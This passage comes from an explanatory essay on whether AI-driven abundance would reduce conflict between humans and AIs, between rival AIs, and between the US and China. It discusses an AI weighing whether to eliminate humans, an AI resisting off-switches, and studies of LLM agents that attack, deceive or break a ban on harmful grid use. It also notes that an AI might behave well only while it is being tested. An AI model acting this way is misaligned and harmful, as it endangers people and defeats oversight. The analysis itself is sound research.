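Finally, the AI might fear that its developers were testing it, or that a more powerful civilisation would punish it. Because the light is worth so little, an AI with linear utility that would lose everything if punished should hold back when it puts the chance of punishment above one in 2.2 billion.

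The same calculation can also favor getting rid of humans. The AI would do better to do so if sparing them added more than a one in 2.2 billion chance that they would build a rival AI and overthrow the first one. Its decision would then depend on safety and hardly at all on the sunlight, and abundance does not reduce the safety motive. An AI that had not yet left Earth would have more reason to get rid of humans, because they could still switch it off and because Earth's resources would be most of what it could reach.

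### Bargaining between humans and AIs

As long as humans can seriously damage AIs, the two sides have a reason to bargain. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to this period. He considers AI systems that reason strategically, have roughly human-level power, and have goals that conflict with human ones. He leaves out much stronger AIs because they would lose almost nothing by fighting and so would have little reason to bargain. In his version of the model, war destroys a fixed fraction of everything in dispute, so, as in the earlier examples, greater wealth alone does not make a peaceful deal easier to find.

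Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's scores on benchmark tests into a chance of victory, and there has been no war between humans and AIs to learn from. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, and germs and poison gas might not harm an AI. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently, and either may bluff. If a war would destroy 20 percent of everything in dispute and each side thought it had a 65 percent chance of winning, each would expect fighting to yield 52 percent of the original total, so no split could satisfy both. Some human leaders may assume that AIs could never fight back, and a leader who felt certain of victory would demand at least 80 percent.

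More wealth would not make AI capabilities easier to measure. Fast growth could make them harder to measure, because last year's estimates would be of little use for judging this year's systems.

The second problem is that AIs are likely to become more powerful. Their abilities have improved steadily as developers used more data and computing power, some skills have appeared suddenly, and AIs increasingly help build better AIs. By Powell's reasoning, a large enough jump in their chance of winning would lead to war. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI to prevent this. But those improvements are the main reason to expect abundance, so a cap that kept power stable would slow the growth that is supposed to make everyone content.

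Goldstein thinks disputes over self-improvement and off-switches would be especially hard to settle, because any concession changes the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans who let an AI improve itself become weaker relative to it. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement. This may be too pessimistic, since Fearon found that rivals can settle disputes over sources of power peacefully if each concession is small. Goldstein mentions this result when he argues that gains in ability are most dangerous when they are sudden.

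Goldstein also worries that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. He gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. By these figures, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Making every payoff a thousand times larger doesn't change that threshold. Human armies have used conventions such as sparing civilians and respecting borders to predict each other's restraint. AIs may have no civilians or cities to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

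A richer world could more easily afford one of his remedies, which is to give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect and homes to lose. He also favours property rights for AIs, so that they could trade with humans and would lose by fighting them. Both proposals use resources to change what each side stands to lose, which abundance alone may not do. But land and property would also make AIs stronger.

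### Rival AIs

According to *The Polarity Problem*, a draft essay on whether one AI or many would be safer, humans might survive as partners in a coalition if several superintelligent AIs existed, but they might also die as bystanders in a long and pointless war between the AIs.

Even very intelligent agents might fight wars that leave them all worse off. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) argues that rational agents fight costly conflicts almost always because of private information, commitment problems or failure to coordinate. The first two are Fearon's main causes of war, and Clifton adds the third. The post was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) also lists unequal information and commitment problems among the factors behind conflict between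 AI systems.

AIs might be much better than humans at proving their military strength without revealing secrets, and at making treaties binding. Two AIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the AIs needed to reach a deal. Had Russia and Japan been able to do this in 1904, Japan could have proved its strength without revealing its war plan. Two AIs could also make a treaty binding by building a new AI whose only goal was to carry it out.

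Clifton doubts that these solutions would always be available in time. Early AIs might be able to start a destructive war before they learn how to inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. An AI that could build a more transparent successor might fall behind its rivals while doing so. Very complex civilisations might be impossible to summarise, so rivals could only learn how willing they were to fight by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

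Binding promises can even cause conflict. Suppose two AIs each commit, without knowing the other's commitment, to fight unless they get 60 percent of the total. Increasing the total would not make these demands compatible. The AIs could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on a procedure to use whenever their commitments clash.

Abundance could also encourage more modest demands. Suppose an AI with logarithmic utility can get 40 percent of the total resources for certain, or demand 60 percent and risk a clash that would leave it with 0.1 units. The larger demand is worthwhile if the risk of a clash is below about 16 percent when the total is 2 units, but only below about 4 percent when the total is 2,000. As in the earlier examples, this assumes that a clash would leave the AI just as badly off however rich the world has become.

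Some AIs might be spiteful, meaning that they would treat harm to a rival as a gain. Clifton warns that training could produce this preference by accident. If developers keep whichever AI scores highest against its opponents, an AI can succeed by lowering its opponents' scores as well as by raising its own. As in the earlier bargaining model, spite narrows the range of peaceful deals. Wealth would not remove this preference, but developers could change the training that produces it.

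### Simulated agents in plenty and scarcity

The arguments so far depend on what AIs turn out to want, and researchers have begun to look for evidence in simulated worlds. In 2017, researchers at Google DeepMind trained pairs of agents by trial and error to play a game called Gathering. The agents earned a reward for each apple they collected. They could also fire a beam that temporarily removed the other player, which earned no reward in itself. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly.

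Firing at a rival took time away from picking apples, so it helped an agent only if the rival was taking apples the agent could have had. Apples were therefore plentiful only when there were more than the two agents could pick. The same supply would have been scarce for faster agents, much as copper or land can become scarce again when an economy grows.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots. Each agent lived on a grid, used energy to move, and died when its energy ran out. It could share energy with a neighbour or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The prompt listed these options but didn't ask the agent to survive. In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food.

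| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with about six trials per entry, so one or two different outcomes would change them a lot. Even so, the models differed strikingly, since the same starvation led one to kill and another to share.

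The study gives weaker evidence about abundance. In one experiment, agents with plenty of energy multiplied peacefully, but Masumori and Ikegami had disabled attacks. In a longer simulation that allowed attacks and had food on the map, GPT-4o agents shared often but still attacked occasionally.

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, compared scarcity with abundance more directly, using 11 models. Four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, and each used one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a grid that supplied homes and hospitals. They were told in the prompt that using the grid was forbidden because it harmed humans. In the scarce version, everyone could survive if each agent took an equal share of the battery. In the two richer versions, the agents started with enough power to survive without taking any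 more.

The copies of Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid an average of 31.3 times per run in the scarce version and 19.7 times in the richest. Abundance reduced the harm by about a third, but the agents still hurt people for power they didn't need. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid in any version. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the 11 models.

Changing the agents had a larger effect than making them richer. Mohammadi and Yavari added a system that told an agent it felt guilty after it used the grid. In the scarce version, this cut Qwen's grid use from 31.3 to 6.9, while moral instructions in the prompt cut it only to 20.8.

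### Sharing a resource that can run out

Other simulations test whether agents can restrain themselves when they share a renewable resource. In the best known, GovSim (Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, 2024), groups of language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a similar resource that collapses if they take too much. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models kept the resource going, mostly because the others failed to think through the long-term effects of their choices. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger models did better. But intelligence doesn't guarantee cooperation. In a related game in which players contribute to a common benefit and can punish those who don't, models designed to reason at length were more likely to leave the contributing to others.

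*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of the effect of abundance. Four copies of a model drew electricity from a shared reserve for 24 rounds. Each was told to keep its own power supply going, and they couldn't communicate. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round, and the versions of the experiment differed only in how fast the reserve refilled.

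When the reserve's maximum refill covered the agents' needs, copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept it healthy. When their needs exceeded the maximum refill by 10 percent, every model overused it. At 20 percent, the reserve averaged 39 to 58 percent below the level at which it refilled fastest. The agents could have avoided this by using a little less electricity. Even purely selfish players would have kept the reserve healthy if they had cared enough about later rounds, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the models to impatient planners.

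The result suggests a threshold, since doubling a supply that already meets everyone's needs would change nothing. It also concerns overuse, not attack, because the agents could harm each other only by draining the reserve.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each agent needed 7 fish a round. In half of the versions of the experiment, the agents could write laws as short computer programs, vote on them, and expel a member. Rehm ran every version 40 times, five times with each of eight models.

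| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round (needed: 35) | Nobody starved, no laws | Nobody starved, agents made laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Tight | falls to 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Too small | falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Abundance made a large difference, but almost half of the groups without laws failed even when there were enough fish for everyone. Laws seemed to help most when fish were plentiful, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, Rehm could not rule out chance as the explanation.

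Rehm then gave the groups in the smallest fishery a common treasury of 100 units. The agents almost stopped proposing to expel anyone, and 27.5 percent of the groups survived without starvation. Giving agents more time to reason instead raised survival by the same amount, but all eleven successful groups did it by removing members. Agents' support for removal also depended on who would be removed. Copies of Qwen 3.5 122B supported their own proposals 85 percent of the time when the law would remove someone else and 3 percent of the time when it would remove them.

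Other recent simulations had mixed results. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), groups of small models competed for a limited resource. They almost never overloaded it when it was plentiful, although agents that formed "tribes" did slightly worse. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world where agents could steal, reproduce and leave messages for later generations. Some aggression persisted when food was plentiful. But the agents with plentiful food also had longer memories than most of the others, and their personalities could include a wish to dominate, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of food.

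In *The Energy Society* (2026), halving the number of available jobs made two agents more successful, perhaps because they had fewer options to sort through. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI traders that were short of stock had 58 percent higher odds of sending deceptive or otherwise improper messages. When other models judged the messages, the odds were 31 to 36 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

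### What a simulated game can show

These games can show how today's models behave when a prompt describes hunger or plenty, but the behaviour depends heavily on the wording. Adding one sentence that told GPT-4o it was a player in a game cut its attack rate from 83 to 17 percent. In Rehm's study, a single sentence could move agents' support for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. Masumori and Ikegami see the attacks as evidence of a real survival instinct. The models may instead be continuing a familiar story in which a starving character turns on a companion. Which explanation is right may not matter much for safety in the short run, because a prompt in a real job could set off the same behaviour. It matters more for predicting an AI with lasting goals of its own, which would also have to consider real losses and retaliation.

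The models in these studies are also smaller or older than the strongest systems in use today. An AI strong enough to fight a state would probably understand its situation far better than GPT-4o did, and might recognise a test and behave well until the test ended.

The simulations are most useful for AI agents that share things like computing power or electricity, since these agents work from similar prompts and can run short in similar ways. They are less useful for the sunlight argument, because "plenty" in these games means roughly enough to survive. None of the experiments compares agents that have enough with agents that have a thousand times more. The games are closer to the hunter-gatherer case, where the first few units of food matter most.

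They also don't measure how quickly an AI's utility levels off or how willing it is to gamble, which matter most in the bargaining models. One hint is that GPT-4.1 mini agents mostly stayed put once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents went on exploring. A better test would offer an agent a choice between a guaranteed half of some total and a gamble that could win it 90 percent, and repeat the offer with totals a thousand times larger. If the agent became more cautious as the total grew, abundance would make it easier to satisfy. Researchers would also have to check that it made the same choices when managing real resources, because a model can describe itself as cautious and then act differently.

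## States with advanced AI: shared gains or preventive attack

Governments could come into conflict over AI well before any AI system has lasting goals of its own. The United States and China lead AI development, and both have nuclear weapons. If their leaders expect AI to bring enormous wealth, they could work together to create it, or each could fear that the other will use it to dominate.

### A share agreed before anyone has won

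MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade and give everyone a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy. They argue that rivals should prefer a sure 20 percent to a 20 percent chance of everything. The same argument applies to the country that is ahead, for which a sure 80 percent of a very large total is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it.

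Suppose, as before, that two rivals hold 1 unit each and that AI will raise the total to 2,000. If they race, the favourite has an 80 percent chance of winning. The winner takes almost everything, and the loser ends up with 0.1. With logarithmic utility, the favourite would accept as little as 14 percent of the total instead of racing, and the underdog as little as 0.04 percent, so both would prefer an 80–20 split to a race. If the loser would instead keep 5 percent of the total, the favourite would need at least 53 percent and the underdog at least 9 percent, which still leaves 38 percent to bargain over.

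With linear utility, the favourite would accept no less than 80 percent and the underdog no less than 20, so a deal is worth no more to them than the race. The case for sharing then rests on the dangers of racing. If a race carried a 10 percent chance of everyone losing control of the AI and getting nothing, the favourite would accept 72 percent and the underdog 18.

The 80–20 odds are plausible. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips and China had 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. If each country's chance of winning matched its share of their combined computing power, the United States would have an 83 percent chance and China 17 percent. Talent, energy and luck would also matter, so the real odds are unknown.

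Timing is the main difficulty. The winner would have no reason to share. In the example where the loser is left with 0.1, the offer starts to shrink even before anyone has won, because the favourite demands more as its victory becomes more certain.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Smallest share it will accept |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 91% |

Once its chance of winning passes 98 percent, the favourite would rather race than accept 80 percent. The two countries therefore have to agree while the outcome is in doubt, when their leaders have the least evidence that superintelligence is coming.

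### How a lead could become permanent

One country could outgrow the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that robots building more robots could double industrial output every few years, or even every few months. Suppose one of two equal states starts growing this way six months before the other. If output doubles every year, the leader would produce 1.4 times as much as its rival. If output doubles every month, it would produce 64 times as much. At today's world growth rate, a six-month head start would put the leader less than 2 percent ahead.

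The other possibility is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals combined. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a definition under which a state with this advantage can get its way through every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. Military force alone would not give a state this advantage if rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

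Disarming a nuclear power would be very hard. If a rival fired 600 warheads and a missile defence stopped each one with 99.9 percent probability, independently of the others, there would still be a 45 percent chance that at least one got through. If a surprise attack had already destroyed 95 percent of the warheads, that chance would fall to 3 percent. The feasibility of disarming a rival therefore depends heavily on whether AI could find submarines and mobile launchers.

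Fearon argues that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Others think spies would soon steal any breakthrough. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that very advanced AI might easily defeat a country that had only today's AI, but the loser of a close race would have AI almost as good as the winner's.

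That is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive, unless AI systems were improving so fast that those months mattered a great deal. But a rival government would not need to be sure that the lead was decisive before using force. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified.

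### Stopping a rival before it wins

MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that AI could set off a preventive war between the United States and China. They call the danger "Thucydides' Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. The cause would be an extreme form of the commitment problem that Powell described. A rival might be glad to share in the abundance but attack anyway because it did not trust the leading state to keep its promise to share.

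In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. According to the summary of the paper in *on the rationality of deterring asi*, the methods range from secretly degrading a model's training to physically damaging the equipment.

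The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, another summary, explains why rivals would step in whether or not a state's superintelligence project succeeded. A state that controlled a superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security, and losing control of it would endanger everyone. A promise to share the gains addresses only the first danger.

An example shows how expected wealth could affect the decision to attack. Suppose a state is sure its rival will win the race if nobody interferes. The rival has promised the state 20 percent of the new total, but if the rival breaks the promise, the state will be left with 0.1. The state can instead sabotage the rival's project, with a 10 percent risk of a nuclear war that would leave it with 0.01. With logarithmic utility, the state prefers sabotage if it thinks the chance of a broken promise is above the threshold in the table.

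| Expected growth of the total | Sabotage ends the growth, and the state keeps the 1 unit it has now | Sabotage only gives both sides an even chance of taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 50% | 42% |
| Thousandfold | 78% | 49% |

Greater abundance makes the threatened state much more willing to wait if an attack would also destroy the abundance. It has little effect if an attack would only put the state back in the AI race, because the state could still gain the abundance by winning.

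Patell and Guest think the danger is lower than the bleakest scenarios imply because a rival would be uncertain about several things at once. It might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries' independence. If the rival thinks each of these claims is 70 percent likely given the ones before, it would put the chance that all three are true at about 34 percent, below every threshold in the table. Small reassurances could therefore be enough to prevent an attack.

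Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous, especially as a response to work that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

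Hendrycks later defended the idea of deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They argue that nations would threaten sabotage anyway if they saw a rival's AI project as an imminent threat to their survival, and that the right safeguards could turn this impulse into stable deterrence.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a weak point. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, which is usually obvious, whereas sabotage would have to come before the rival had done anything hostile, based on a guess about how close it was to success. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what is running inside it. Debs and Monteiro's argument about hidden weapons programmes applies here, since a state that cannot see what its rival is doing may attack a project that was never a threat.

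Sabotage could also delay abundance, because the same large AI projects might produce both the wealth and the military threat. If rival states disabled every project large enough to frighten them, they would all stay poorer for longer. To spare projects that were merely profitable, they would need a way to distinguish them from the threatening ones.

### Does the race have a finish line?

Some critics think it is a mistake to divide countries into winners and losers from AI. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the Bennett School, a policy institute at the University of Cambridge, compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that can raise incomes in every country that uses it well. On this view, the leading AI companies do compete for a limited market, but people have mistaken this for a contest between nations. Electricity took decades to raise productivity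 noticeably, because factories and households first had to find good uses for it.

If AI spreads in the same way, a country a year behind in research could still be ahead in the number of hospitals and factories that use AI. No country would reach a point of victory after which offers to share gains lapsed. Countries would keep bargaining over trade and standards, and no single breakthrough would be worth a preventive war.

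The comparison with electricity may understate how quickly a lead could grow, because AI systems, unlike electric motors, already do much of the engineering of new AI systems. Segal thinks superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving with more data and computing power, but he says it "is not a given". If AI can improve itself rapidly, he expects the gap between the leading countries and the rest to widen, perhaps too far for them to catch up.

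The critics also need to address what governments believe. If both governments think there is a finish line, they may race, steal and sabotage even if none exists. Calling AI a race could help cause one, which is one reason Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking China. They think China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence.

States could also agree that nobody will build superintelligence for now. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to test the common objection that every state would have reason to break such a moratorium. The result depends on each state's capacity, how much the winner would gain and how uncertain the outcome is. Under some conditions a moratorium is in each state's own interest, although the room for one appears limited at present.

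Expected abundance makes a moratorium harder to justify, because a moratorium would postpone the wealth as well as the danger. Suppose two equal rivals with linear utility each hold 1 unit, and the winner of a race would get 10 and the loser nothing. Racing has an expected value of 5 for each if the AI stays under control, so they would prefer to stop only if the chance of losing control were above 80 percent. If the winner would get 1,000, that chance would have to be above 99.8 percent. Rivals who cared more about avoiding ruin than about getting rich would stop at a much lower risk. Agreeing to build the AI together and share the gains would avoid this trade-off, provided each side believed the other's promise.

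### Making a promise that survives victory

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would respect their independence even if it gained a decisive advantage. They identify two problems with any such promise. A penalty for breaking it that seems large today might mean little to a country that AI had made vastly richer and more powerful. Intentions also change. Voters can replace a president who made the promise sincerely, and leaders may become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

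Abundance worsens the first problem. Suppose the country that wins the race has promised its rival 20 percent of the total of 2,000 units. Breaking the promise would gain it 400 units. Even if the winner had staked everything both countries own today, which is 2 units, it would lose only half a percent of what it gained. The prospect of great wealth makes a deal attractive to both sides beforehand, but it also makes almost any penalty too small to enforce the deal.

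The penalties that governments usually rely on are weak for other reasons too. A leader who breaks a public promise may lose the trust of voters and allies, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that could overpower everyone would need allies less. Spending money now to show good faith does not help either, because an aggressive country would gladly spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was strong enough to dominate.

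A better approach is to stake something that grows with the economy or that AI cannot multiply. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Historical treasures might also keep their value even if AI made most goods abundant. But a country with overwhelming military power might be able to take back its stake, so the host would have to notice the attack and act quickly. Patell and Guest regard these schemes as speculative and politically very unlikely today.

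The alternative is to make domination impossible. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with an attack on another country's independence, or build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, which Drexler proposed in the 1980s. Rivals would then have to verify that the known AI systems have these limits and that no secret systems exist. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking a large share of the computing power in the United States. Each generation of AI would also have to pass its limits on to the next, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

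Companies complicate this because they, not governments, build the most advanced systems. U.S. private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, by Segal's figures, while the government spent about $3.3 billion on civilian AI research in fiscal year 2025. A promise from Washington would therefore have to bind firms as well as the armed forces. Rivals may see little difference between the two. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military experts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

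### Treaties that AI systems enforce

AI might provide the enforcer that agreements between states lack. No state has wanted to hand its weapons to an institution run by humans who might favour its rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could bind their automated armies to obey a treaty, or build "treaty bots" to enforce one.

A modest version, which Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi call "treaty-following AI", leaves each country in charge of its own AI. Before acting on its owner's instructions, the system would check them against the text of a treaty and refuse any that broke it. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a study of how law lags behind AI, points out that this assumes an AI can really reflect on legal questions and reach a decision. The owner could also tamper with the system, since anyone with full access to a model can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it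 refuse requests. A rival would therefore need to know that nobody had altered the system since the last inspection.

The more ambitious version gives the weapons to an AI that both countries have built and inspected. Neither side could then attack the other, and a country falling behind would have no reason to strike while it still could. Both governments would save what they now spend on arming against each other. They would not need to trust the AI completely, because even an imperfect enforcer might be better than a preventive war. As armies and economies come to rely on AI, leaders may also get used to trusting it with important decisions.

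But such a treaty might fix the balance of power permanently, so each side would have a reason to become as strong as possible before it took effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI could make an agreement last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret it. Hammond et al. warn that the same ability to make binding commitments could also aid extortion and brinkmanship. For example, a state could programme its weapons to fire unless a rival gave in, then truthfully say it could no longer stop them.

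A more basic objection is that war may come before AI can help enforce a treaty. Leaders can start to fear a rival's superintelligence as soon as they believe it is on the way, but nobody can use AI to enforce a treaty until reliable systems exist and both sides trust them. Developing hardware that could prove how a country is using its AI chips might alone take several years, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. If each year of waiting carried a 5 percent risk of war, the total risk over five years would be about 23 percent.

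Higher stakes could also push governments to negotiate sooner, and AI might help them find terms and share secrets safely. No one can calculate whether governments will be able to enforce an agreement before fear leads one of them to attack, but each side can influence the outcome. A country with a comfortable lead could slow down to allow time for a treaty, as MacAskill and Moorhouse propose. It would first have to convince its rival that it was not using the time to prepare for victory.

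### What Washington and Beijing have done

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, arguing that the technology would help China's military. China has restricted exports of minerals that other countries need, including gallium, germanium and rare earths. In October 2025 it announced much wider rare earth controls, and President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Later that month Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, and each country suspended its newest export rules for a year. Each side probably agreed to this truce more because the other could hurt it than because it hoped for shared wealth.

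American chip policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell China one of its more powerful chips if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. This inconsistency may reflect a conflict between profiting from chip sales and keeping a military advantage.

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. The two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, and the White House gave almost the same account. According to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government wrote "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI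 in general, so the wording does not mean that the two leaders were negotiating about superintelligence.

The visit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but it brought lower tariffs on $30 billion of "non-sensitive goods" in each direction (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Limiting the cuts to these goods fits Powell's explanation of relative gains, since it excludes goods that could make a rival stronger in a war.

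Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He told CNBC that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own and that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

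The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi were warm towards each other in public but left their disagreements over chips and export controls unresolved.

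So far, the expectation of plenty seems to have intensified the rivalry between the US and China more than it has eased it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The agreements between the two countries mainly concern accidents and loss of human control, which both governments have reason to fear however rich they expect to become. Neither government has publicly offered the other a guaranteed share of what AI produces.

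It is hard to say how much of the rivalry comes from AI. The trade war between the United States and China began in 2018, before most politicians had heard of superintelligence, and the two countries also disagree over Taiwan and other matters. The controls might exist even if nobody expected AI to make the world rich. The talks are only a few months old, and governments often start with small agreements on safety before trying larger ones.

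The chip controls also affect the bargain that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose. If they work, they raise the American chance of winning a race, so the United States could demand more. In the earlier example, the favourite demanded 14 percent of the total at an 80 percent chance of winning but 91 percent at 99 percent. China, with worse prospects, might accept less. But a country that expected to lose would also have more reason to sabotage its rival, and, as in Monteiro and Debs's model, it would lose more growth to the restrictions as the technology improved.

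## Whether resources in space would end competition

Space holds enough energy and material that every rival on Earth could in principle have more than the whole planet now supplies. The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times the energy that reaches Earth, so an AI that collected the rest would lose very little by leaving Earth its light. If the world's 8 billion people divided the Sun's output equally, each would have more than 2,000 times the energy that humanity uses today. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that spacecraft could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars.

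These figures describe the level of abundance. Whether abundance would reduce conflict between rivals also depends on how long growth could continue and who gets access to the resources.

### How long the plenty would last

Humans now produce energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, which robots that build robots might allow, it would match all of that sunlight in about 35 years. Industry would have to move into space well before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

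The Sun emits about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a civilisation that already used as much as Earth receives would need only 31 more doublings to use the Sun's whole output. If its energy use grew 30 percent a year, that would take 82 years. At 3.5 percent, roughly today's rate of world economic growth, it would take 625 years.

Once an economy used all of the Sun's energy, the next supply would be more than four light years away, so travel time would limit how fast the supply could grow. In a century, ships moving at almost the speed of light could reach roughly 15,000 stars, most of them dimmer than the Sun. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would need 250 billion times as much energy by then. The volume of space within reach grows with the cube of time, so the supply could grow by only about 3 percent a year after the first century and 0.3 percent a year after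 the first thousand years.

Fast growth would therefore use up the surplus within a few generations, and rivals would again be dividing a nearly fixed total. That total would be enormous, so agents whose needs level off might still prefer a safe share to a fight. But much would depend on how much each agent held when growth slowed.

### A lead without an attack

A state that wants more land on Earth usually has to take it from somebody, but in space it may only have to arrive first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country or company that grabbed space resources early could come to dominate the others without attacking them or making them poorer in absolute terms. They compare this with Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still owes much of its power to that land. The comparison is imperfect because Russia had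 to conquer many of the people who already lived there.

Suppose two equal rivals expand into space at the same rate, but one starts five years earlier. Neither takes anything from the other, and both keep growing until they are using all of the Sun's output.

| Growth per year | Leader's final share | Follower's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 54% | 46% |
| 30% | 79% | 21% |
| 100% | 97% | 3% |

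On Earth, followers often catch up because the leader's growth slows while theirs continues. In space, the follower would have nothing left to grow into. It would also have to lift its equipment out of Earth's gravity while the leader was already building in space.

The follower would still be vastly richer than it is today, but if it foresaw a 3 percent share, it might attack early, like the declining state in Powell's model. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if such grabs clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. That prospect might deter a grab, but if it didn't, the intervention could become a war.

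A race for unowned resources is also wasteful. In the earlier contest over a fixed prize, two rivals together spent half the prize's value trying to win it, and ten would together spend 90 percent.

### Hanson's wildfire

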